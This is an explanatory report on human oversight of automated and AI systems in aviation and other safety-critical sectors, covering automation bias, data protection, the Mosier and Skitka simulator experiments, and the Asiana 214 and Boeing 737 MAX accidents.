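# Transparency, privacy and automation bias in human oversight of AI in aviation and other safety-critical sectors

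## Human oversight, automation bias, transparency and data protection

Human oversight means that a person monitors an automated system and can reject, correct or stop what it does. This overseer may be a pilot, an air traffic controller, a clinician, a driver or a security officer. Aviation, medicine and road transport depend on overseers to catch the errors of machines, a growing number of which use artificial intelligence (AI). Whether overseers catch these errors depends on their attention, working conditions and knowledge of the system. Checking whether they do requires records about staff and the public, which data-protection law restricts.

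On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 passenger jet and a Boeing 757 freighter were converging at 36,000 feet over Überlingen, in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance device that tracks nearby aircraft by radio and, when a collision threatens, tells the crew to climb or descend. The devices on the two aircraft coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". At 21:34:49 UTC, the controller in Zurich told the Tupolev crew to descend. Seven seconds later, their TCAS told them to climb. The voice recorder captured one crew member pointing out that it said "climb" and another remarking that the controller was guiding them down. They kept descending. The Boeing's crew, following their own TCAS, were also descending. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after the Tupolev's TCAS instruction to climb, killing all 71 people on board the two planes.

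The official inquiry found that the main causes were shortcomings at the Swiss air traffic control service and ambiguous procedures for using TCAS. TCAS follows fixed rules and is not AI, but the crew faced a choice that people overseeing AI can also face. They had about half a minute to choose between the machine's advice and a contrary instruction from the controller, who also told them to look for the other aircraft on the wrong side. Current guidance from IATA, the international airline association, removes most of that choice by requiring pilots to follow the TCAS order even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction.

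### What an overseer needs

Sectors where failures are rare but grave keep a human check largely because nobody can test a system against every situation it will meet. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, gives the example of a self-driving car that relies on road markings. If the markings are missing, worn or tampered with, the car may not recognise the problem or hand over control. People may also judge unusual cases better than a machine. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) collect several hopes of this kind in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* and treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight.

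A human in charge also gives the public someone to hold responsible, but that operator may take the blame when the system as a whole has failed. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a column in The Straits Times, describes this danger using the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone".

Sterz and colleagues consider an overseer effective if and only if the overseer has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power means that the overseer can take some action that would avert the harm, and epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to choose that action. Self-control means being able to decide on the action and carry it through, and fitting intentions mean wanting to do so. In daily work, meeting these conditions requires information, time, skill and authority, as well as motivation.

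An overseer needs to know what the system is doing, where it tends to fail and what an intervention would do. The time an overseer needs varies with the task. The European Data Protection Supervisor points out that a reviewer can quickly confirm that a photograph shows a person driving, but needs longer to judge whether the driver is committing an offence.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that organisations install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working. The operator cannot redo the machine's calculations in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Deskilling makes this judgement harder, because people who no longer do a task unaided lose the ability to do it, and with it part of their ability to notice when the machine does it badly.

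Overseers can have formal authority to override a system but be unable to use it in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of help. Its advisors had the formal power to change a classification, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore counts authority as real only where overriding the system does not harm the overseer's career. The lack of a real choice also seems to change how overseers see their own role. *Don't blame me* (2026) presents an experiment with a simulated drone crash in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than participants with a meaningful choice.

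### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, even when other information contradicts it. A classic definition, which Sterz and colleagues quote, describes the output as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), automation bias is the only psychological bias the EU's AI Act mentions by name.

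Automation bias produces two kinds of error, which *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes in standard human-factors terms. A person commits an error of commission by following wrong advice, as when a doctor accepts a mistaken diagnosis from a program. An error of omission is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a security officer waves a bag through when the scanner raises no alarm. Researchers first measured both in flight simulators.

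Complacency, a related idea, means monitoring an automated system less closely than its reliability warrants. It can begin long before the system makes a mistake. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, which treats complacency as a matter of attention, with people looking less often at the channels that automation already covers. On that account, a complacent overseer may have no mistaken belief about the machine. They have moved their attention to other work, as the employer often intended when buying it.

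The remedy for automation bias is calibrated trust, which matches how reliable the system is in the situation at hand, rather than general suspicion. An overseer who accepts nearly everything from a system that is nearly always right may be well calibrated, but doing the same in fog would be reckless if the system's cameras work poorly there.

People also ignore good advice, which human-factors researchers call disuse. According to *Trusting the Tool*, false alarms are a frequent cause. There is a large body of evidence of disuse from TCAS. Drozdowski and Michalski analysed radar data from nine million flight hours for EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, and report the results in *What's Going On Up There?*. They could classify only 38% of TCAS orders as followed. In 58% of cases, the crews did not follow the order or flew in the opposite direction. Compliance was markedly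 better 12 seconds after the order, but almost a third of the responses were still wrong. In the full report, *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) conclude that pilots often do not fly these orders correctly.

These figures show how often crews depart from the machine's advice, but they are a poor measure of distrust because a slow or clumsy response looks much like a refusal on radar. The improvement after a few more seconds suggests that many crews were merely late. The study did not examine the reasons, but it does show that a person and a machine can fail together in ways other than over-reliance, which matters for the arithmetic below.

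### Transparency, explanations and personal data

Transparency and explainability, though often treated as one thing, help an overseer in different ways. Transparency means disclosing that a system exists, what it does, what data it uses and what its limits are. Explainability is a system's ability to give a person usable reasons for a particular output. For example, a manual provides transparency when it states that a conflict-detection tool performs badly in thunderstorms, while a display provides an explanation when it shows the controller which two flight paths led the tool to propose a particular turn. A system can be transparent without being explainable, since an airport can tell passengers everything about a face-recognition gate and still be unable to explain why it rejected one of them.

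The AI Act distinguishes the provider, the organisation that develops an AI system or has it developed and markets it, from the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Much of the information about the system's limits has to come from the provider. The deployer decides what its staff see and what it tells the public.

Evidence is mixed on whether explanations reduce automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* cites some findings that explanations can increase over-reliance, and others that they reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with solving the task alone. This makes sense because an explanation helps if it makes the output easier to check independently, but may do harm if it only makes the output more persuasive. The EDPS adds that explanation tools usually clarify a system's routine behaviour and may not reveal its weaknesses in unusual cases, where the overseer matters most.

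Transparency and oversight both involve personal data, which is any information about an identifiable person. Data protection is the set of legal and technical limits on collecting, using, keeping and sharing this information. One of its principles, data minimisation, requires an organisation to handle only the personal data it needs for its purpose. European law gives extra protection to special categories of personal data, including health data and biometric data (such as facial measurements or fingerprints) used to identify someone.

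Passengers, patients and other members of the public have an interest in these limits because the system processes their data and the overseer reviews it. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, calls for interfaces that mask sensitive data not strictly required for the review. For example, a reviewer deciding whether a gate misread a passport photograph does not need to see the traveller's medical notes.

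Under the same checklist, organisations should also collect data on overseers' own performance by recording and analysing every override, measuring average reaction times, and documenting the accuracy and speed of each operator's response to simulated faults. These are personal data that an employer could use for training or discipline, and an overseer who expects discipline has a reason not to override. To try to limit that risk, the checklist includes systemic reviews after failures instead of scapegoating, and a right to halt the system without fear of reprisal. However, an organisation that stops keeping these records loses its main way of finding out whether its oversight works.

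### The arithmetic of oversight

Suppose a machine gives the wrong output in a share *e* of all cases. The overseer's catch rate *c* is the share of those errors that they detect and correct. Their false override rate *f* is the share of the machine's correct outputs that they wrongly replace. Two sorts of error then remain: machine errors that slip past the overseer, *e*(1 − *c*), and new errors that the overseer introduces, (1 − *e*)*f*. Together they give

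combined error = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Without the overseer, the error rate would be *e*, so oversight reduces errors only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*. This means the overseer must be right in more than half of their overrides.

The formula assumes that each case has only two possible answers, such as "threat" and "no threat", so replacing a correct output always produces an error. It also assumes that the overseer corrects every error they catch. With many possible answers, or too little time to act, an overseer can spot a mistake and still end up with a wrong result.

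The numbers in the following table are invented. In each row the machine is wrong in 2% of 10,000 cases, which makes 200 errors.

| Overseer | Catch rate *c* | False override rate *f* | Machine errors left | Errors added | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 200 | 0 | 2.00% |
| Attentive | 50% | 1% | 100 | 98 | 1.98% |
| Inattentive | 20% | 1% | 160 | 98 | 2.58% |
| Deferential | 20% | 0.1% | 160 | about 10 | 1.70% |

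The attentive overseer catches half of the machine's errors but barely reduces the total, because correct outputs outnumber wrong ones 49 to 1 and overriding 1% of the correct ones adds almost as many errors as the overseer removes. The inattentive overseer has the same 1% false override rate but catches only 20% of errors, so the machine would do better alone. The deferential overseer also catches 20% but rarely overrides correct outputs, and gets the best result in the table. The catch rate alone therefore cannot show whether oversight works, since the inattentive and deferential overseers have the same catch rate but opposite effects on total errors.

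The condition is harder to meet when the machine is more accurate. If the machine erred in only 0.2% of cases, an overseer with a false override rate of 1% would add more errors than the machine makes, even with a perfect catch rate. The catch rate would also probably fall, because vigilance declines when errors are rare, as the EDPS notes.

However, some errors do more harm than others. Suppose letting a machine error through does *k* times as much harm as spoiling a correct output. The overseer then reduces total harm if *kec* exceeds (1 − *e*)*f*. The inattentive overseer in the table does so when *k* exceeds 2.45. A missed bomb is far more than 2.45 times as bad as an unnecessary bag search, so a security service may rationally keep an overseer who raises the total number of errors. A wrong override in a cockpit can itself be fatal, so the total number of errors is a better guide to harm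 there.

Organisations seldom know all the terms. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. Officers might agree that often because the system is good and they use it sensibly, or because they approve whatever appears on the screen. Under the two-answer simplification, the officers improved accuracy only if they were right in more than half of the remaining 5%. The EDPS checklist suggests tracking both the error detection rate and the frequency of overrides. This is an improvement because *f* can be calculated from these two figures and the machine's true error rate. But finding the true error rate requires someone to establish the right answer in each case.

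One way around the difficulty is to plant known errors. Threat Image Projection, a technique used in airport X-ray screening, inserts fictional threat items into the images at unpredictable intervals and immediately tells screeners whether they found or missed them. The share of planted items that screeners find gives a direct measure of their catch rate. However, planting items also makes threats appear more often than they normally would, which may keep screeners more alert and inflate the measured rate.

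### Automation bias with AI

Much of the vocabulary above comes from research on autopilots, alarms and other systems without AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) separates evidence on such systems from evidence on AI. It reports that, in settings such as aviation and task monitoring, automation bias leads users of non-AI systems both to overlook problems the system fails to flag and to act on its incorrect advice. For AI, it reports evidence of the bias in highly automated tasks and in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and notes that evidence on generative AI has accumulated since the January 2025 edition. The strength and duration of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and the user's accountability for the result.

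Their main experimental example is a randomised study in which 2,784 participants labelled data with suggestions marked as coming from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort or when they held more favourable attitudes towards AI. In the formula, extra effort and favourable attitudes both lowered *c*. Labelling data differs greatly from landing an aircraft, so the effect cannot be assumed to be the same size in aviation. The finding about effort is still a warning for any workplace where rejecting the machine's output takes more work than accepting it, such as a written justification instead of one click.

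Bengio and colleagues list possible countermeasures: giving users accurate expectations of the system, making them think slowly before they accept a suggestion, holding them more accountable for decisions, and running "reliance drills" that test employees for over-reliance. They think the usefulness of these measures depends heavily on context. Researchers have limited access to data on how people use AI systems in practice, and few studies have followed users over long periods. Bengio and colleagues consider it highly speculative that declining skills could weaken human oversight of AI in critical sectors.

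## Flight-simulator experiments on automation bias

In the 1990s, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka led experiments that produced much of the early evidence for automation bias. Working with NASA, they tested professional pilots in a cockpit simulator and students on a simpler computer task. The student experiments could compare people who had an automated aid with people who did the same task without one.

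### A false engine-fire warning

In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the traditional dials. The researchers built automation failures into the simulated flights so that pilots could make both omission and commission errors.

In one simulator experiment, virtually all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). They were flying from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays very similar to those of a Boeing 747-400. The warning came from the engine indication and crew alerting system (EICAS), which displays engine data and warnings. The researchers had reminded the pilots during preparation that five other indicators of an engine fire were available.

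On a questionnaire after the flight, the same pilots answered that an EICAS message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Without other signs of fire, they thought it safer to leave the engine running. Ignorance therefore cannot explain the error, since they knew the rule and had recently heard a reminder of the other indicators. Their answers also contradict the defence that shutting down the engine was the cautious choice because a real fire is worse than a lost engine.

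When the pilots explained their decision, they "remembered" several other indicators that had confirmed the fire, none of which had been present. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, calls this a phantom memory. She suggests that experience can work against pilots because it leads them to see what they expect to see. Phantom memories make overseers' own accounts weak evidence of what they checked. An investigator who relied on interviews would have concluded that these pilots had confirmed the fire before acting.

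Aviation Today also mentions a separate study in which 25% of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews whose equipment sensed the aircraft's state automatically. That comparison suggests that the automation changed what crews did. The engine-fire result has no comparison group, so it cannot show this on its own. It also concerns one of the most urgent warnings a pilot can receive, and the same pilots might have been slower to act on a minor fault.

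### The same task with and without an aid

People also miss problems without automation, so a missed problem in an automated cockpit does not prove that the automation caused the miss. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes how her team addressed this difficulty in an experiment published in 1999. Until then, the team had treated the claim that automation makes people less vigilant as a working assumption.

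Eighty students each flew eight simulated trials of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred on a symbol for their aircraft, a task that ran continuously and took most of their attention. They also watched four gauges, pressing a button whenever one entered a red zone, and pressed another button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map. The eight trials included 100 of these gauge and map events.

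Half the students had an automated monitoring aid that announced events and indicated which button to press. The experimenters told this group that the aid could miss events or give wrong directives, but that the gauges and the map were always accurate. The aid missed six events and gave a wrong directive on six others. The other half of the students had only the gauges and the map.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
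|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 on which the aid was silent | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong directives followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | – |
| Correct responses on the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses on all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The students with the aid missed about 13 times as many of the six unannounced events as the students without it. They also followed nearly two-thirds of the wrong directives, even though the same screen showed the correct information. In this group, 23% followed all six wrong directives, and only one student followed none.

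Yet the aid improved performance overall. In the previous section's formula for combined error, *e* is 12%, because the aid was wrong in 12 of 100 events. On average, the students responded correctly to 5.64 of those 12 events, a catch rate of 47%. They responded wrongly to 4.97 of the 88 events on which the aid was right, so *f* is 5.6%, although this figure includes slips and missed responses as well as deliberate overrides. The combined error is 11.3%, compared with 16.3% for students without the aid. A machine that carried out the aid's directives by itself would have had an error rate of 12%. The students with the aid removed 5.64 machine errors and added 4.97 of their own, so their oversight prevented a net total of only 0.67 errors per 100 events.

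Whether the aid made the task safer depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Students with the aid gave 11.2 more correct responses than the unaided group on ordinary events and 6.2 fewer on the planted failures. If a mistake on a planted failure did more than 1.8 times as much harm as a mistake on an ordinary event, the students would have done less harm without the aid. In a cockpit the ratio could easily be higher. But aircraft warning systems presumably fail much less often than 12% of the time, which favours keeping them.

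The students underestimated the aid's reliability. They estimated that it announced about 81% of events and gave correct directives about 82% of the time, while the true figure was 94% for both. They still checked it too little to catch most of its wrong directives, so overestimating its reliability does not explain why they followed it. Students made more errors of both kinds if they believed that the aid made their responses more accurate or that it let them hand over responsibility for the gauges and the map (correlations of 0.44 to 0.66). These students had received an accurate warning about the aid's reliability, which suggests that such warnings may do little for people who think they can leave monitoring to the aid.

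### Training, accountability and a second crew member

Airliners carry two pilots partly so that one can catch what the other misses. Skitka tested this safeguard in a follow-up experiment with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. They did the same task over four trials, again with six silent failures and six wrong directives. In each pair, one student flew and pressed the buttons while the other helped to monitor.

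The experiment also tested two other remedies. One was training, which had three versions. Some students learned that they could check the aid's directives, and others that they must check them. A third group was told to check them and also learned what omission and commission errors are and how to prevent them. The other remedy was to display the word "Verify" with every directive, which was done for half of the students.

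Only the training that named the errors worked, and only for commission errors. Students who received it still followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong directives (43%), about a third fewer than the 3.84 followed after the ordinary training. Students instructed that they must check followed 3.31. The word "Verify" made no difference. None of the remedies significantly changed the number of omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six.

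One possible reason for the difference is that a directive can remind trained people of what they have learned, whereas nothing reminds them when a system fails silently, so they would have to keep checking throughout the flight. The "Verify" prompt also appeared at the right moment, but it accompanied every directive, right or wrong, and students may have stopped noticing it. The EU's AI Act requires measures to make overseers aware of automation bias, and this experiment gives that approach some support for commission errors but none for omission errors.

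More surprisingly, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, in their published account of the crew study, found that pairs were as likely as individuals to miss unannounced events and to follow wrong directives. If two people each missed 31% of the unannounced events independently, both would miss only about 10%. One possible explanation is social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group. Skitka cites an earlier experiment in which people watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone.

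However, the pairs in Skitka's experiment differed from an airline crew. The second student had to work through 75 multiplication problems while monitoring, as a substitute for a co-pilot's other duties. Airline pilots also train together in procedures for checking one another, which the students had no chance to develop. A parallel NASA study with professional crews still found automation bias, but it had no pilots flying alone for comparison. It therefore shows that a second pilot does not eliminate the errors, but not whether a second pilot reduces them.

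In Mosier and Skitka's 1998 experiment, the researchers made some pilots more accountable than others, but this had no significant effect on their performance. Mosier recounts that when the researchers afterwards compared pilots by how accountable they said they felt, those who felt more accountable had checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. She takes this as a sign that accountability encourages careful checking. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more.

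A later student experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), was more encouraging. Students held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds. Professional pilots may already feel so accountable that an experimenter can add little, whereas students have less at stake. If so, employers would gain more from rewarding accuracy where staff are now judged mainly on speed than from reminding experienced staff that they are responsible.

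### Complacency as a matter of attention

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review explains both kinds of error in terms of attention. In its account, a person has several tasks at once, one of which a machine performs. As the machine keeps working correctly, the person checks the information behind its output less often and spends the time on other tasks. Nothing bad happens, which encourages the person to check even less.

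Checking the instruments less does no harm until the automation fails. If it fails silently, the person misses the problem because they are not looking at the instrument that would reveal it, which is an omission error. If it gives a wrong instruction, the person may follow it without checking, which is a commission error. Noticing a failure lowers trust and draws attention back to the instruments. Later experiments suggest that failures change people's behaviour more strongly than a period of reliable operation does.

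A person can check an instrument and still not use the reading. Those later experiments suggest that people make commission errors in three ways. They may check only some of the relevant information, see a contradictory reading and dismiss it, or look at the reading without taking it in. The third would make a count of glances misleading, since an overseer could look at every instrument and still miss the contradiction.

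The design of cockpit displays can make such contradictions hard to see. Mosier argues that pilots of modern aircraft have to reason carefully about whether their instruments agree, but pictorial displays encourage quick, intuitive judgements. Her example is an Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg in 1992. The pilots apparently intended to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the aircraft was in a mode in which "–33" meant a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. The two settings look similar, so a glance at the panel could have reassured the crew.

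Time pressure adds to the problem. In a 2007 study, Mosier and colleagues gave pilots contradictory information, and the pilots generally responded sensibly by taking longer and checking more. But when they had to reach a diagnosis quickly, as pilots must after an engine-fire warning, they searched less thoroughly, missed relevant information and were less accurate.

Skitka's student data partly support the attention account. The students rated the aid as less reliable than it was, so their errors are easier to explain by reduced checking than by a mistaken belief about the aid. But if they had moved their attention from the gauges to the joystick task, they should have tracked better than the unaided group, and the difference was not significant. Both groups also reported the same effort and difficulty. Perhaps the aided students saved too little attention to improve their tracking, or they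 didn't use it for anything in particular. Skitka gave a simpler explanation in an interview with Aviation Today, saying that people like to take short cuts.

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, and that it affects experts as well as novices. Naming the errors in training reduced one kind of error by a third, which is compatible with their conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate". A reduction of that size is still worthwhile for an organisation choosing a training course.

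### How often a reliable instrument needs checking

In 2000, the human-factors researchers Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to how their colleagues used the word "complacency". A person monitoring several instruments cannot watch them all continuously. How often they should check each one depends on how quickly it can change, how likely it is to show a problem and how serious it would be to miss one. A very reliable instrument needs few checks. Even someone who divides their attention optimally will therefore miss some failures, so a missed failure is not evidence of complacency. To show complacency, a researcher must establish how often the person should have checked the instrument and show that they checked it less often.

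The objection applies well to Skitka's omission errors. In her task, a gauge that entered the red zone returned to normal after 10 seconds if the student did not respond. Suppose that a student glances at the gauges at regular intervals and recognises a problem whenever one is visible. A glance every 10 seconds catches every problem, and a glance every 20 seconds catches half. A student who looks every 17 seconds misses 41%, the average rate in the group with the aid. (Two of the six unannounced events were on the map, so this is only a rough illustration.)

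Students without the aid also had more reason to look, because they had to notice all 100 events unprompted, or one every 40 seconds on average. The aid announced all but six events, so students who had it needed to catch only one unprompted every 11 minutes on average. Glancing less often was a reasonable response for them, given the demanding joystick task. The experiment did not specify how serious a missed event was compared with poor tracking, so we cannot tell whether they cut back too far.

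Parasuraman and Manzey agreed that claims of complacency need such a standard, but replied that some experiments provide one. In Manzey's laboratory, participants supervised a simulated life-support system using an aid that diagnosed faults. For each fault, the researchers could list the readings a person had to check to confirm the diagnosis. They measured complacency as the share of these checks that the participant skipped, so they did not have to infer it from missed failures.

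This reply meets the demand for a measurable standard, but it does not settle what the standard should be. Fully confirming every diagnosis may take more time than it is worth when the aid is nearly always right. Moray and Inagaki's point therefore still matters in practice, because any organisation that employs overseers has to decide how many checks it wants and give people the time to make them. If it expects full verification but has only enough staff for occasional checks, its overseers cannot meet the standard.

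Commission errors are harder to excuse as efficient monitoring, because a wrong directive still draws attention to a possible problem and identifies which reading to consult, so the person can check it with one well-timed glance. Skitka's students could still argue that 94% of directives were right and that a mistake in a laboratory has minor consequences. The pilots in the engine-fire experiment could not, because a shutdown is a serious step and virtually all of them had acted on less evidence than their own standard, stated on the questionnaire, required.

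### From scripted aids to AI

None of the aids in Mosier and Skitka's experiments was AI, and the researchers decided in advance when each aid would fail. But the attention account does not depend on how a machine produces its output, so it gives a reason to expect similar errors with AI. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports a related error outside aviation. Among 28 pathology experts, wrong AI advice overturned initially correct judgements at a rate of 7%, although the AI improved performance overall. That rate is not comparable with the 65% for Skitka's students, who made no independent judgement before they saw the aid's directive.

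People overseeing AI may also lack an advantage that the people in the simulators had. Skitka's students knew that the gauges and the map were always accurate, so they could settle any doubt about the aid by looking at them. An overseer of AI often has no such reference. A pathologist, for example, can compare a program's estimate of the share of tumour cells in a tissue image only with their own reading of the same image, which may also be wrong. Training people to verify the machine's output will help less where they have nothing more reliable to verify it against.

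## Two accident cases: Asiana 214 and the Boeing 737 MAX

The automated systems involved in the crash of Asiana Airlines flight 214 in 2013 and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 followed fixed rules and did not use machine learning. Flight recorders let investigators reconstruct what the systems and the pilots did almost second by second. On the Asiana flight, which crashed in San Francisco, three pilots believed that a system was controlling their speed when it was not. In the MAX crashes, a system acting on a false sensor reading repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the pilots had to work out what was wrong while dealing with several other warnings.

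### The approach to San Francisco

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 arriving from Seoul struck a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco. Three of the 307 people on board died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and published its findings in *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014).

The pilot flying was an experienced captain who was still training on the 777. An instructor supervising a trainee for the first time sat beside him, and a third pilot observed from the jump seat. The day was clear, but the trainee had never flown a real 777 on a visual approach without a glideslope, a radio beam that guides aircraft down to the runway. He felt stressed about doing so, according to *Operational Factors*, an NTSB presentation on the accident.

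A controller asked the crew to keep their speed at 180 knots until they were five nautical miles from the runway. They managed the descent badly and reached that point well above the normal path. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected an autopilot mode called "flight level change", which takes the aircraft to whatever altitude the crew has set. Less than a minute earlier he had set 3,000 feet, the altitude to climb to if they abandoned the landing. The aircraft was already below 3,000 feet, so the autopilot started a climb.

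He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This switched the autothrottle, which adjusts engine power to keep a chosen speed, to "hold". In that mode, the position of the levers sets the power and the autothrottle does not control speed. The word HOLD appeared in green on a display in front of each pilot, but none of the three noticed.

A routine action nearly corrected the mistake by chance. On visual approaches, Asiana pilots had an informal practice of turning off both flight directors, which display steering guidance, and then turning one back on. On this flight, the two were never off at the same time. If they had been, the autothrottle would have returned to its speed mode and kept the aircraft at 137 knots, the correct approach speed.

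Asiana's procedures required the approach to be stable by 500 feet. At that height the speed had just reached 137 knots and the aircraft was only slightly too high, so either reading alone would have been reassuring. But the engines were still at idle and the aircraft was descending at 1,200 feet per minute instead of about 700. The crew should have abandoned the landing and climbed away, which is called a go-around. They continued the approach, and the lights beside the runway that show pilots whether they are too low turned red one after another.

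According to a talk by two of the investigators, reported in *Lasting Impact* (Rosenkrans, 2015), the instructor took about 17 seconds to detect the low speed and the pilot flying took at least 24. The crew realised at about 200 feet that they were low and slow, but they did not start a go-around until they were below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer climb in time. Roger Cox, one of the two investigators, counts 28 seconds between the speed first falling below 137 knots and the instructor pushing the throttles forward.

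### What the Asiana crew believed

Shortly after the crash, all three pilots told investigators that the autothrottle should have engaged by itself and kept the selected speed. They had some reason to think so, because the 777 has a "wakeup" feature that turns on the autothrottle when the speed stays below a set minimum for one second. But the feature does not work when the autothrottle is in hold mode.

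Many of the other 777 pilots investigators interviewed did not know about this exception either, according to Cox's *Automation exceptions and flight path management*. Boeing's manual described it unclearly and the airline's training slides left it out. The simulator training demonstrated the wakeup feature without showing when it would fail to engage. One Asiana instructor had encountered the exception several times in flight and warned his students, including the pilot flying that day. The airline never put his warning in its manuals or asked Boeing for clarification. Despite the instructor's warning, the pilot flying told investigators that he was "astonished" when the autothrottle did not maintain speed, FlightGlobal reported from the NTSB's hearing.

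The autothrottle worked as Boeing had designed it, so an audit that counted only its malfunctions would have recorded none. The pilots misunderstood which tasks the autothrottle was doing. An organisation that measures an overseer's catch rate by planting faults could miss this weakness, because a crew might respond well to every fault and still not know when a correctly working system stops protecting them.

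Mistaken belief seems to have mattered more here than among Skitka's students, who underestimated their aid and still checked it too little. If the autothrottle had guaranteed a minimum speed, the pilots could sensibly have saved attention by looking at the airspeed less often. William Bramble, the NTSB's human-performance investigator, made a similar point in the talk that Rosenkrans describes, saying that pilots look where they expect to find something. He added that people monitor automated readings less as their manual work increases, and that practice and training rarely eliminate this tendency. The crew had plenty of manual work because their late descent had left them several tasks to do in the last minutes.

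This case also provides the standard that Moray and Inagaki require for judging monitoring. Pilots must check airspeed often on an approach with the engines at idle, because it can fall quickly and a low aircraft has little time to recover, so 17 seconds was too long. The NTSB attributed the poor monitoring to expectancy, workload and fatigue as well as reliance on automation, and how much each contributed cannot be determined from a single accident.

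Lack of practice made the low speed harder to notice. Asiana encouraged its pilots to use as much automation as possible, and they usually left the autopilot on until 1,000 feet. After the pilot flying disconnected the autopilot, he did not adjust the trim, which relieves the force a pilot must apply to the controls. He was therefore already pulling on the control column with 15 to 20 pounds of force, and the few extra pounds needed as the speed fell were easy to miss. The NTSB thought that with more manual flying in training he would most likely have recognised the loss of speed and added power.

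The other two pilots did not provide an effective check either. Because this was a training flight, the instructor was doing some of the trainee's work, and the trainee deferred to him more than a captain normally would. Each thought the other was responsible for starting a go-around. The trainee also feared failing his training flight if all four runway lights turned red. This gave him a reason to correct the path, but it also drew his attention to the lights when he needed to watch the speed.

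### Complexity and the Asiana recommendations

Asiana accepted that its crew had failed to monitor the speed but also blamed the aircraft's design. It argued that the autothrottle should have maintained speed even after the pilot put it in hold, and US and European regulators had already warned Boeing about the problem, according to KQED. According to AINonline (2014), the airline also complained that the low-speed alert came too late for the crew to recover. Boeing replied that the crew had "numerous cues", both visual and tactile.

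The NTSB's findings support part of each position. It named four crew failures as the probable cause: the pilots mismanaged the descent, unintentionally turned off automatic speed control, monitored the speed inadequately and delayed the go-around. It listed as contributing factors the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot and the inadequate description of these systems in Boeing's documents and Asiana's training. The NTSB also agreed with Asiana that an alert developed for cruising flight may be ineffective near the ground. An alert for landing may have to account for the aircraft's height and how long the engines need to respond.

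The recommendations reflect this division. In its *Safety Recommendation* (2014), the NTSB asked the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to require better 777 training, including a demonstration of when the autothrottle does not protect against low speed. It also called for a review of the 777's speed control, to help manufacturers make such systems more intuitive, and for rules requiring low-energy alerts suited to each phase of flight. It asked Asiana to allow more manual flying. Cox reads this last recommendation as implying that pilots need a plan for taking over when the automation does something unexpected, whether or not they understand why.

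### How MCAS worked

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s. Boeing's tests showed that these engines and their housings tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle becomes too high, the wing stalls and loses lift. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabiliser, a small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

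The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes the original version of MCAS, which operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. A high reading from either of the two angle-of-attack sensors was enough to trigger it. The pilot could stop or reverse the stabiliser's movement with the trim switches on the control wheel, but if the reading was still high five seconds after the pilot used them, MCAS moved the stabiliser again.

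A Lion Air crew encountered the fault on 28 October 2018. The left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right, and the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, ran for the whole flight. After the nose moved down several times, the captain used two cutout switches to disconnect the electric trim. He turned it back on, saw the problem return almost at once and turned it off again. The crew adjusted the trim by hand and landed safely.

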